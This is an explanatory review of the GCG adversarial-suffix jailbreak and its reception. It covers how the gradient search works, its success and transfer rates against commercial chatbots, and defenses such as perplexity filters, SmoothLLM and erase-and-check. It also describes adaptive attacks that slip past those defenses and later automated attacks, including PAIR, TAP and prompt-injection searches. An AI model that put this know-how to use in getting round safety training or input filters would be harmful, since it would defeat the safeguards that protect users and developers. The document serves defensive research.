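# Reception, defenses and critiques of the GCG jailbreak attack by Zico Kolter and colleagues

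## What the GCG attack showed in 2023

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an automated method for finding strings of text that make a chatbot answer harmful requests its developer trained it to refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues published it in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, after sharing early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The six authors included Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University. The team ran the search on small models that anyone can download, and some of the resulting strings, many of them close to gibberish, also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account for general readers, Zou, Wang and colleagues report more than 400 citations in under a year.

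Two positions Kolter later took bear on how to judge the work. He chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt the release of systems it finds unsafe, as Fortune (2025) reported. He is also co-founder and chief scientist of Gray Swan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use the company's products for testing and protecting models, according to Link (2026) in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*.

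### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of internet text. This gives it useful abilities, but also the ability to produce threats, malware and instructions for crime. Developers then train it further to curb such output. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a sequence in which they show the model examples of good answers, have people compare answers, and then reward the model for the kind of answers people preferred. After this safety training, the model refuses most plainly worded harmful requests. It can still retain the harmful capabilities, and NIST describes attackers who try to recover them.

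A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. Before GCG, people wrote nearly all jailbreaks in ordinary language, using a role-play or a false pretext. Wei and colleagues, in *Jailbroken* (2023), traced the success of these jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other, for instance with a harmless-looking instruction about how to begin the answer. Second, safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than general training, so the model can understand a strange input without having learned to refuse it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the second point about more recent systems, saying that safety training uses relatively little data and tends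 to overfit to the patterns in it. GCG arguably exploits both weaknesses, since it uses text unlike anything a person would write to push the model to begin its answer by agreeing.

### How the search works

Researchers had known for a decade that tiny, calculated changes to an image can make a neural network misread it, but in June 2023 it was still unclear whether safety-trained chatbots had a similar weakness. That month, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried the existing text-search methods on Vicuna, an open chatbot. The better method drew out the chosen toxic words in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the methods were poor, the team tested the methods on the older model GPT-2, using puzzles that brute force had already solved. The better method solved only 11% of them, and 31% when it could change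 ten times as many tokens, which showed that the methods were poor. The team also attacked models that accept pictures as well as text, and succeeded every time by adjusting the picture. They conjectured that a stronger text search would break text-only models too. GCG appeared a month later, with Carlini and Nasr among its authors.

Images are easier to search than text because pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can adjust each one slightly in whichever direction helps. There is nothing halfway between two words. A model such as Llama has about 32,000 possible tokens, so even a string of ten tokens has about 10<sup>45</sup> possible combinations, far too many to try.

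GCG adds a string, the adversarial suffix, to the end of a harmful request and leaves the request itself alone. It then changes the suffix to make one outcome more probable: that the model's answer opens with agreement. Carlini and colleagues had found that a model which begins with harmful output tends to carry on with it. An agreeable opening also suits any request, whereas a complete harmful answer would be only one of many possible answers to a single question. Zou and colleagues write the quantity to reduce, the loss, as

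$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

$x_{1:n}$ stands for the $n$ tokens the model receives, including the suffix, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ stands for the $H$ tokens of the opening the attacker wants. The probability $p$ is the product of the probabilities of those $H$ tokens, each given everything before it. If an opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, then $p$ is about 0.35 and the loss is about 1. If each probability is 0.1 instead, the loss is about 23.

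The gradient of the loss is its slope, which shows how the loss would change if the input changed slightly. Tokens cannot change slightly, but the numbers the model uses to represent them can, so a program can compute the slope as if part of one token could be swapped for part of another. This only roughly predicts the effect of a whole swap. GCG therefore uses gradients to shortlist promising swaps, measures the true loss for a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. An older method, AutoPrompt, did nearly the same, but at each step it chose one position in the string before comparing swaps, while GCG compares swaps across all positions. Zou and colleagues were surprised by how much this seemingly minor difference mattered.

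All this requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. Someone who can only send prompts and read the answers has black-box access. White-box attackers seem unrealistic for a commercial chatbot, but NIST explains that researchers assume white-box access mainly to test a system against the worst case.

### Results on the models attacked directly

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it gets a compliant answer. Zou and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful strings, and ran their direct attacks on Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

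The stricter test, on 100 of the strings, required a model to output the given string word for word. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2. AutoPrompt, the best of the earlier methods, succeeded on 25% and 3%.

On harmful requests, where any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success, GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt depended heavily on the model. With a separate suffix for each request, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests for Vicuna and AutoPrompt on 95%; for Llama 2, the rates were 56% and 45%. Zou and colleagues also searched for universal suffixes, optimizing one string over 25 requests and testing it on 100 new ones. On Llama 2, GCG's universal suffix worked for 84% of the new requests, oddly more than its tailored suffixes had managed, while AutoPrompt's worked for 35%. On Vicuna, both methods reached 98%. Vicuna was evidently weak enough that AutoPrompt,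 an older search method, could break it with the same set-up, so the case for GCG as the stronger method rests on Llama 2 and on the exact-string results. In a later general account, Zou and colleagues described GCG as the "first-ever automated jailbreaking method", which is hard to reconcile with the Vicuna results.

The reported success rates also depend on what counts as compliance. The GCG paper allows for human judgment about whether an answer is a refusal. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an early study of defenses against GCG, attributes a cruder rule to Zou and colleagues and adopts it. Under this rule, an attack succeeds if the answer contains no phrase from a fixed list of apologies, refusals and words such as "illegal". A rambling, useless answer can therefore count as a success, while a harmful answer that contains the word "illegal"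 counts as a failure. These rates are better evidence of how often a model failed to refuse than of how much usable help it gave.

### Transfer to commercial chatbots

An attack transfers when someone finds it on one model and it works on another. Transfer made GCG a concern for companies that keep their weights secret. The team had not planned to test transfer. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had been attacking Meta's open chatbot when Zifan Wang decided to try ChatGPT, and to their surprise the attack worked.

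For the systematic test, Kolter and colleagues prepared three suffixes on Vicuna and a related open model, Guanaco, plus a longer string that combined the three. They tried these on 388 requests that were not used in the search, with the following attack success rates:

| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of the four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
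| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The figures people usually quote come from the right-hand column, where a request counts as a success if at least one string worked on it. That is a fair model of an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates the power of any one string by an amount that depends on the model. On GPT-3.5 the longer combined string reached 79.6% by itself, while on PaLM-2 no single string did better than 36.1%. The PaLM-2 count is also more generous because the model's answers varied at random, and Zou and colleagues drew eight for each prompt and looked for a single compliant one. This gave the attack up to 32 chances per request.

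Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table. The introduction gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, a later summary gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and the table's 57% for exact strings on Llama 2 appears once as 55%. The differences are small, but the attack's success rate on GPT-4 is above half in the summary and below half in the table.

Some of the successes also depended partly on human work. One author took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 and spent at most 30 seconds rewording each, and nearly all of them then succeeded with the suffix attached. On Claude 2, the automated strings worked for about eight of 388 requests, and the example shown in the paper needed a human-written exchange before the attack.

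### The larger claim

Zou and colleagues did not present the immediate danger as grave. Human-written jailbreaks were already in wide circulation, and Fredrikson told Carnegie Mellon University that the direct harm from a chatbot's objectionable text "may not be especially severe". The worry was about later systems that act without supervision, and about whether the prevailing approach to safety could ever protect them. That argument rests on three premises:

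- Automated attacks are faster and stronger than jailbreaks that people write.
- Attacks found on open models transfer to closed ones.
- Defenses that developers add to a finished model will fail, as they did in computer vision.

The claim about speed and strength starts from the observation that developers had mostly prepared their models for people trying to trick them by hand. Zou and colleagues write on the paper's website that an automated search can produce a "virtually unlimited number" of attacks. This is persuasive about speed, but the paper offers little evidence about strength because its experiments compare GCG with other automated methods and leave out the better human-written jailbreaks of the time. The closest substitute was a short instruction to begin the answer with agreement, which raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 from 8.0% to 13.1% and had no effect on PaLM-2 or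 either Claude model. The 30-second rewordings suggest that human effort still added a good deal.

Direct evidence shows that the attacks transfer between models, but Zou and colleagues doubted how widely. The attacks succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and hardly ever on Claude 2, a trend they admitted "speaks somewhat against" the prediction that attacks would keep succeeding. They also suspected that the trend might be misleading. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, making it in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5, and researchers on image attacks had long known that attacks transfer easily between a model and its copy. If that explains the high success rate on GPT-3.5, the rate is weak evidence about closed models in general. Likewise, the low rate on Claude 2 may reflect the lack of an open copy of Claude on which to develop attacks. Zou and colleagues proposed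 settling the question by building such copies of Claude and GPT-4. Similarity to ChatGPT does not obviously explain the 66.0% success rate on PaLM-2, and they took transfer to unrelated models as a sign that models trained on similar text may share the weakness.

Zou and colleagues based their pessimism about defenses on computer vision. Developers in that field, they wrote, almost never use the best defenses, because these require too much computation, make the model worse at its ordinary work and usually stop only a narrowly defined kind of attack. Detectors that screen inputs had fared no better. Once attackers know about a detector, they search for an input that fools both it and the model. Zou and colleagues expected this kind of attack, called an adaptive attack, to defeat the filter that appeared to screen messages in Claude's chat interface. They did not try this attack or test any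 other defense. They left open whether developers could train a model on GCG's own attacks until it resisted them, and how much that training would weaken its abilities.

The paper mentions in passing a weakness in the analogy. An attacker can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice, but a change to even one token is almost always visible. A suffix of scrambled words at the end of an ordinary request is conspicuous, and software can scan for it.

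## Perplexity filters and other defenses on the input

The simplest way to scan for a suffix like GCG's is to measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. The model reads the text in order and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

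If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of one in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Fluent prose has low perplexity, but GCG's strings score high because the search picks tokens for their effect on the target model, whether or not they make sense together.

A long prompt can hide a short adversarial suffix from a perplexity filter. Suppose 180 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and the 20 tokens after them have a perplexity of 5,000. The formula averages logarithms, so the perplexity of the whole prompt is $\exp(0.9\ln 20 + 0.1\ln 5000)$, or about 35, which looks harmless. A filter can also check short windows, perhaps ten tokens at a time, and flag the prompt if any window scores too high. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a related method that scores individual tokens together with their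 neighbors, which also shows where the adversarial string is.

### Detecting GCG's strings

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts, 79 human-written jailbreaks for GPT-4, and about 175,000 harmless prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The rest were above 200, except for some in which the search had not yet changed its starting string.

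Some harmless prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which adding a second "d" to the end of "This film is good" raises its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045. GCG prompts, by contrast, are fairly long because they consist of a complete request plus a suffix, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length.

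They judged it by its F2 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall $R$ (the share of attacks that the classifier flags):

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

Under this formula one missed attack costs as much as four false alarms. The classifier scored 94.2% on the test set, against 87.2% for the better of two simple perplexity thresholds. It caught 355 of the 359 real GCG attacks and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was much like that of ordinary prompts. (The paper's text attributes every miss to the human-written prompts, but its table shows the four missed GCG attacks.)

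The 355 hits, 27 misses and F2 of 94.2% imply only one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. But the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collections, and one collection supplied two-thirds of them. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that data closer to real use would be better.

### The cost of false alarms

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* gives a less favorable estimate. Neel Jain and colleagues tested filters on five open models with six or seven billion parameters, and each model measured the perplexity of its own input. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in the GCG benchmark, so that a request without a suffix would always pass.

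The whole-prompt filter stopped every GCG prompt on four of the five models and 99% on the fifth, and the windowed filter stopped them all. But the filters also flagged some of a set of ordinary instructions. Averaged over the five models, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% across the models.

Because attacks are rare among real prompts, a filter with such a false-positive rate would flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches every attack but flags 6.3% of harmless prompts. The filter would raise about 63,000 false alarms, and only about one in 630 flagged prompts would be an attack. At the rate implied by Alon and Kamfonas's test, the same service would see about 40 to 80 false alarms. A company would have to measure the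 rate on its own traffic to know which figure is closer.

Jain and colleagues thought it would be "untenable" to drop one harmless prompt in ten. They suggested passing flagged prompts to a second defense, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

### Attackers who know about the filter

In these tests the attacker ignored the filter. Jain and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, in which they added perplexity to the loss that GCG reduces, so the search looked for strings that were both fluent and effective. As they gave more weight to fluency, the attack success rate fell to the plain request's rate or lower. At the highest weight where the attack still worked, almost all the strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one.

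Even so, some attacks got past the filter. When Jain and colleagues shortened the string, average attack success rose from 32% to 52%, and the share passing the windowed filter rose from 17% to 32%. If the two outcomes were independent, about one request in six would have got past both the filter and the model.

This was still a much better result for the defender than computer vision would suggest. Jain and colleagues limited it to the optimizers of 2023, whose weakness "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." They had good reason for caution, because Carlini and colleagues had shown that failing to find an attack is weak evidence that a defense works.

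*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites two later automated attacks, both called AutoDAN, that get past perplexity filters by producing natural-looking text. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) links the growing interest in such attacks to the filters.

In *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 3%. But the success rate stayed at 90% for a popular human-written jailbreak and at 69% for PAIR, an automated attack that uses one language model to write persuasive prompts for another.

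The same holds for more recent models. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 jailbreaks written in ordinary language, most of them from public sources, on six open models. Their perplexity detector flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. As of late 2026, perplexity filters still work well against GCG's original gibberish but are nearly useless against fluent jailbreaks.

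### Rewriting the prompt and retraining the model

Jain and colleagues also tried having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the target model. A paraphrase usually keeps the request and drops the gibberish suffix. GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, both close to the rate for requests without the suffix. On Alpaca it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Most of that small improvement probably came from ChatGPT sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful request.

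Paraphrasing also lowered performance on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and the target model then thanked the user for the information.

An attacker who has the paraphrasing model's weights can probably defeat this defense. Jain and colleagues used GCG's search to find an input that made Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, reproduce an adversarial string exactly. They expected the attack to be much harder if the defender kept the paraphraser secret.

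Retokenization, a milder change, splits tokens into smaller ones, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing", to try to break the combinations on which a suffix depends. At the best setting, it cut GCG's success rate to 52% on both Vicuna and Guanaco, but on Falcon the rate rose from 70% to 78%. Vicuna also answered more harmful requests that had no suffix, 11% instead of 6%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to refuse only requests with normal tokens. On AlpacaEval, Vicuna's score fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

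The last defense was adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse by showing it attacks. Finding one GCG string could take hours, so Jain and colleagues instead trained on harmful prompts that people had written, paired with refusals. GCG still succeeded on 95% or 96% of requests, almost the same as before, and the AlpacaEval score fell by one to four points. When they also trained the model away from harmful answers, it ended up repeating the same token for almost any prompt. The model never saw GCG's own strings, so these results don't settle whether training on them would work, a question Zou and colleagues had left open.

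### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) based their defense, SmoothLLM, on the fragility of GCG's suffixes. Changing 10% of the characters in a suffix could reduce the attack success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. A defender does not know which part of a prompt is the suffix, so SmoothLLM makes several copies of the whole prompt and changes random characters in each. The model answers every copy, a separate test checks which answers comply with a harmful request, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

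Voting is useful because a single altered copy may still work as an attack. If $\alpha$ is the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, then with $N$ copies the defense succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this comes to 99.4%. With $\alpha = 0.3$ it is only 15%, so voting weakens the defense when an attack usually survives the changes.

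To calculate $\alpha$ and so obtain a guarantee, Robey and colleagues assumed that a suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it stops working as soon as $k$ of its characters change but always works with fewer changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption "rarely holds in practice". In their tests on Llama 2 and Vicuna, success rates declined gradually as they changed more characters. One curve they fitted to GCG attacks on Llama 2 gives a success rate of about 4% after six changes and levels off near 1%.

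They proposed a weaker guarantee that allows a small probability of failure, which the defender estimates from known attacks. This is more realistic, but a defender would need new measurements for each new kind of attack. They tested it only on models with seven billion parameters and assumed an attacker who does not adapt to the defense.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM's random character changes do not provide, so they attacked a similar system that does provide them and transferred the resulting strings to SmoothLLM. These strings did no better than ordinary GCG strings. As with Jain and colleagues' test, a better search might have found strings that did.

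SmoothLLM multiplies the number of queries for every prompt, including harmless ones, although two copies were enough to cut GCG's success on Llama 2 from 52% to about 3% with one type of change. Altering the text also makes ordinary answers worse. Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when 5% of characters were changed. A variant that answers the original prompt once the vote has cleared it removed the loss in quality on a test of following instructions.

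### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues offered a guarantee that does not depend on how an attacker found the string. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed a maximum of $d$ tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the system flags the prompt.

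If an attacker adds a suffix of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so erase-and-check flags the attack whenever the filter would have flagged the request alone. Its guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which was 92% when Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter. With a small classifier that they had trained for the task, it was 100% on a test set of 120 requests.

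The guarantee doesn't hold if the suffix is longer than $d$. It can cover strings in the middle of a prompt, or tokens scattered through it, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. With the small classifier, checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. Each additional check can also flag a harmless prompt by mistake. In the suffix setting, the method wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of harmless prompts. ChatGPT wrote those prompts, and real ones may be messier.

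### How the two methods have fared

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared these defenses in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, which proposes a competing one. For each defense, the table gives the success rates against Vicuna of GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer automated attack that combines jailbreak strategies. The last column gives Vicuna's accuracy in following harmless instructions.

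| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 80% | 37.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |

SmoothLLM worked well against GCG and roughly halved PAIR's success, but it also halved instruction accuracy. These results are presumably for the basic version, not the variant that answers the original prompt. When Lin and colleagues adapted PAIR to each defense, its success rate rose to 60% against SmoothLLM and 12% against erase-and-check.

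*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), a successor to SmoothLLM, rewrites the prompt while preserving its meaning instead of changing random characters. In Lin and colleagues' test, the better version of this defense kept most of the instruction accuracy and cut PAIR's success rate to 22%. However, such rewrites can also preserve jailbreaks that depend on meaning. When Pratap and colleagues tried the method on ordinary-language jailbreaks, the average success rate rose from 13.3% to 16.0%.

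Erase-and-check did surprisingly well against attacks that its guarantee does not cover. JailbreakBench also found it the most robust of the three defenses, and on Vicuna it cut the human-written jailbreak's success rate from 90% to 1%. This is probably because the safety filter recognized the harmful request inside the fluent text, which it could do without any erasing. GCG itself still succeeded on 17% of requests in the same test. JailbreakBench used harder requests and a different filter, and the method can guarantee no more than its filter can detect.

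Results from Pratap and colleagues are less encouraging. On average, jailbreaks succeeded 13.3% of the time with no defense, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. Four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks with no defense, so these averages depend mostly on the other two. The small differences mean little, because one model's rate rose from 0% to 5% even under the perplexity filter, which can only block prompts, not make a model comply. Erase-and-check barely changed the average despite erasing up to half the prompt, as expected when a jailbreak is spread through the whole text with no suffix to remove.

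## Whether automated attacks matter more than human-written jailbreaks

The defenses that stop GCG's suffixes do much less against fluent jailbreaks, which people write by hand and language models can now write too. This puts pressure on two of Zou and colleagues' premises: that automated attacks are faster and stronger than human-written ones, and that attacks found on open models transfer to closed ones. The first premise is hard to test as it stands, because attacks differ a good deal in what they require:

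- Gradient search, which includes GCG and successors such as I-GCG, requires the model's weights and can take hours of computing for one string.
- Search without gradients tries changes to a prompt and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's answers or, in some versions, the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens.
- In PAIR and TAP, one language model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's answer and revises the prompt. This works with black-box access, but it costs queries and needs a capable attacking model that will agree to do the job.
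- People need only a chat window. Their time is expensive, and their skill varies enormously.

### People against algorithms

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the most direct comparison of automated and manual attacks, and two of GCG's authors helped write it. The researchers attacked 12 published defenses with methods adapted to each one. The original tests of most of these defenses had found attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

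The team made almost no use of GCG. They ran gradient search against only one defense, a protective prompt called RPO, and the attack succeeded 96% of the time. A language model they had trained with reinforcement learning to write attacks reached 98%. They judged gradient attacks "still unreliable" and recommended methods that work directly on the text.

Nasr and colleagues explain the disappointing results of automated attacks on language models by comparing two other fields. In computer vision, simple algorithms break defenses far more effectively than any person could, and researchers expected the same with language models. In ordinary computer security, attackers use automated tools, but the best attacks still depend on human ingenuity. They think language models have turned out to be more like computer security.

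A contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes compared people with an automated search at prompt injection. In this kind of attack, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) will read while working for someone else. The people and the search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%.

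The 69% came from a search that, unlike GCG, used no gradients. One language model proposed changes to the hidden text, another scored the results, and the program built on the better attempts. The contest compared hundreds of people with a single run of this algorithm, with at most 800 queries per case. Most of the people's attempts failed. In the challenges for which Nasr and colleagues list results, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any version of GPT-5. Three people tried all 29 cases; the best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. One skilled person therefore did about as well as one run of the algorithm, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would improve the algorithm's score significantly.

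The search also needed few queries, succeeding every time against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense after a median of 13. GCG's standard set-up, by comparison, evaluates the target about 256,000 times to produce one short suffix.

The contest doesn't show how people compare with algorithms at jailbreaking. Nasr and colleagues tested RPO and circuit breakers, two defenses against requests for harmful help, only with automated attacks. In JailbreakBench a human-written jailbreak did slightly better than GCG on Vicuna, but almost any method could break Vicuna.

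Jailbreaking by hand has probably become harder since 2024. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) cites Matt Fredrikson, a GCG author who now runs the company. By his account, contestants in its first public contest, in September 2024, broke some Chinese open models within minutes, and clever contestants could usually break even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson says developers have since made their models substantially more robust, and that attacks on agents take more technical skill, so fewer people are both able and willing to try.

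### Which automated attacks work best

Gradients gave attackers a large advantage on at least one older model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *TAO-Attack* that GCG succeeded on 54% of harmful requests to Llama 2, compared with 10% for PAIR and 4% for TAP. I-GCG, which varies the response opening that the search aims for, reached 100%. On Vicuna and Mistral, all four methods succeeded at least 90% of the time, so the results on those models show little difference between the methods.

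Such comparisons are unfair in one respect, because a perplexity filter would catch GCG's gibberish and pass PAIR's prose. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, held every attack to the same standard of fluency. They counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and used the counts to calculate perplexity. They set a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass, applied it to every window of eight tokens, and modified each attack to stay within it. These are the attack success rates for three of the five attacks, with four of the ten models shown separately:

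| Model attacked | GCG | Random search | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24% | 63% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 96% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30% | 91% | 27% |
| Vicuna-13B | 60% | 95% | 17% |
| Average of ten models | 24% | 82% | 13% |

A random search that uses no gradients did best. GCG came a distant second, ahead of PAIR. Without the limit on fluency, random search averaged 89% and GCG 28%, so the limit made surprisingly little difference. Boreiko and colleagues measured computation but did not equalize it, because each attack kept its own stopping rule. Random search still had the highest success rate for the computation it used.

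These results also weaken the case for the windowed perplexity filter that Jain and colleagues tested in 2023. Boreiko and colleagues adapted random search to that kind of filter, and it still succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 90% without a filter, although it needed about seven times as much computation.

Some features of the study probably make random search look stronger than it is. The attack places each request inside a fixed template, which may explain part of its success. PAIR relied on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, to write its prompts. The fluency limit was also loose. Under a stricter limit that would reject 5% of ordinary text, random search struggled to exceed 25% success on Llama 2, but a company might not accept so many false positives.

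Fluent attacks can overtake GCG when a stronger model writes them. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GPT-5 to write TAP's attacks in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Against agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. They attribute the gap to GCG's unstable search under a reasonable computing budget. They also found that more capable models write more effective attacks, unless safety training makes them refuse to write any. Attacks like TAP should therefore improve as language models do, while improving GCG requires changes to its algorithm.

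GCG does especially badly on some newer open models. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a success rate of 5% on Llama-3-8B, against 77% on Mistral, and attributes the low rate to Meta's safety training. That explanation seems to overstate Llama 3's robustness. In Boreiko and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded only 9% of the time on the same model before they imposed the fluency limit, but random search reached 95%, so Llama 3 evidently resists GCG more than it resists attacks in general.

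Part of the problem may be that GCG aims to make the answer open with agreement. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can open this way and then refuse or write something harmless. Boreiko and colleagues found that Gemma-7B often refused immediately after the agreeable opening.

Gradient search has improved as well. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new white-box attacks that got 80% of harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens messages, compared with 48% for I-GCG, the best earlier method. This is good evidence that gradient attacks have not reached their limit, but it does not show that they threaten closed models. The new algorithms also worked on other open models, including one that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, but they had to be rerun with the new target's gradients because the finished strings did not carry over.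 Success against the safeguard meant only that it labeled a harmful request as safe, not that a chatbot then answered it. The researchers see no "step change in jailbreak strength", and they found that the agents mostly recombined published ideas.

### Transfer since 2023

Outsiders can use gradient attacks against a closed model only through transfer. In 2023, Zou and colleagues' best short suffixes worked on between a third and a half of requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, but on hardly any to Claude 2.

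Better searches later raised the attack success rates for some commercial models. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* describes suffixes that succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a broader search to develop suffixes on Llama 2, which raised GCG's transfer rate from 43% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 45% to 57% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

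The Flash-Lite result shows that suffixes from a 2023 open model can still work on a commercial model from 2025. But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and Xiao and colleagues did not test any company's strongest model. Whether a model's weights are secret also doesn't seem to determine whether the suffixes work. In the same experiment, the improved suffixes worked on only 7% of requests to Gemma-7B, whose weights anyone can download.

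*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports lower transfer rates for GCG, 17% on GPT-4 and 15.5% on GPT-3.5, compared with 9.5% and 7.5% for prompts from TAP. It treats GCG's rates as a sign that models share fundamental weaknesses. The rates are hard to interpret because GCG succeeded only 9% of the time on Llama 2 itself in that study, while Xu and colleagues report 54%. Either the study's search was weak or its standard for success was stricter.

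Automated attacks have done much worse against frontier models. Hofer and colleagues found that GCG strings from small open models did not transfer to agents built on GPT-5. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier rates because it concerns prompt injection, which is harder than jailbreaking in that the agent has to carry out a particular action, not just produce text. Even TAP, which could query GPT-5 and adjust to its answers, succeeded only about 5% of the time.

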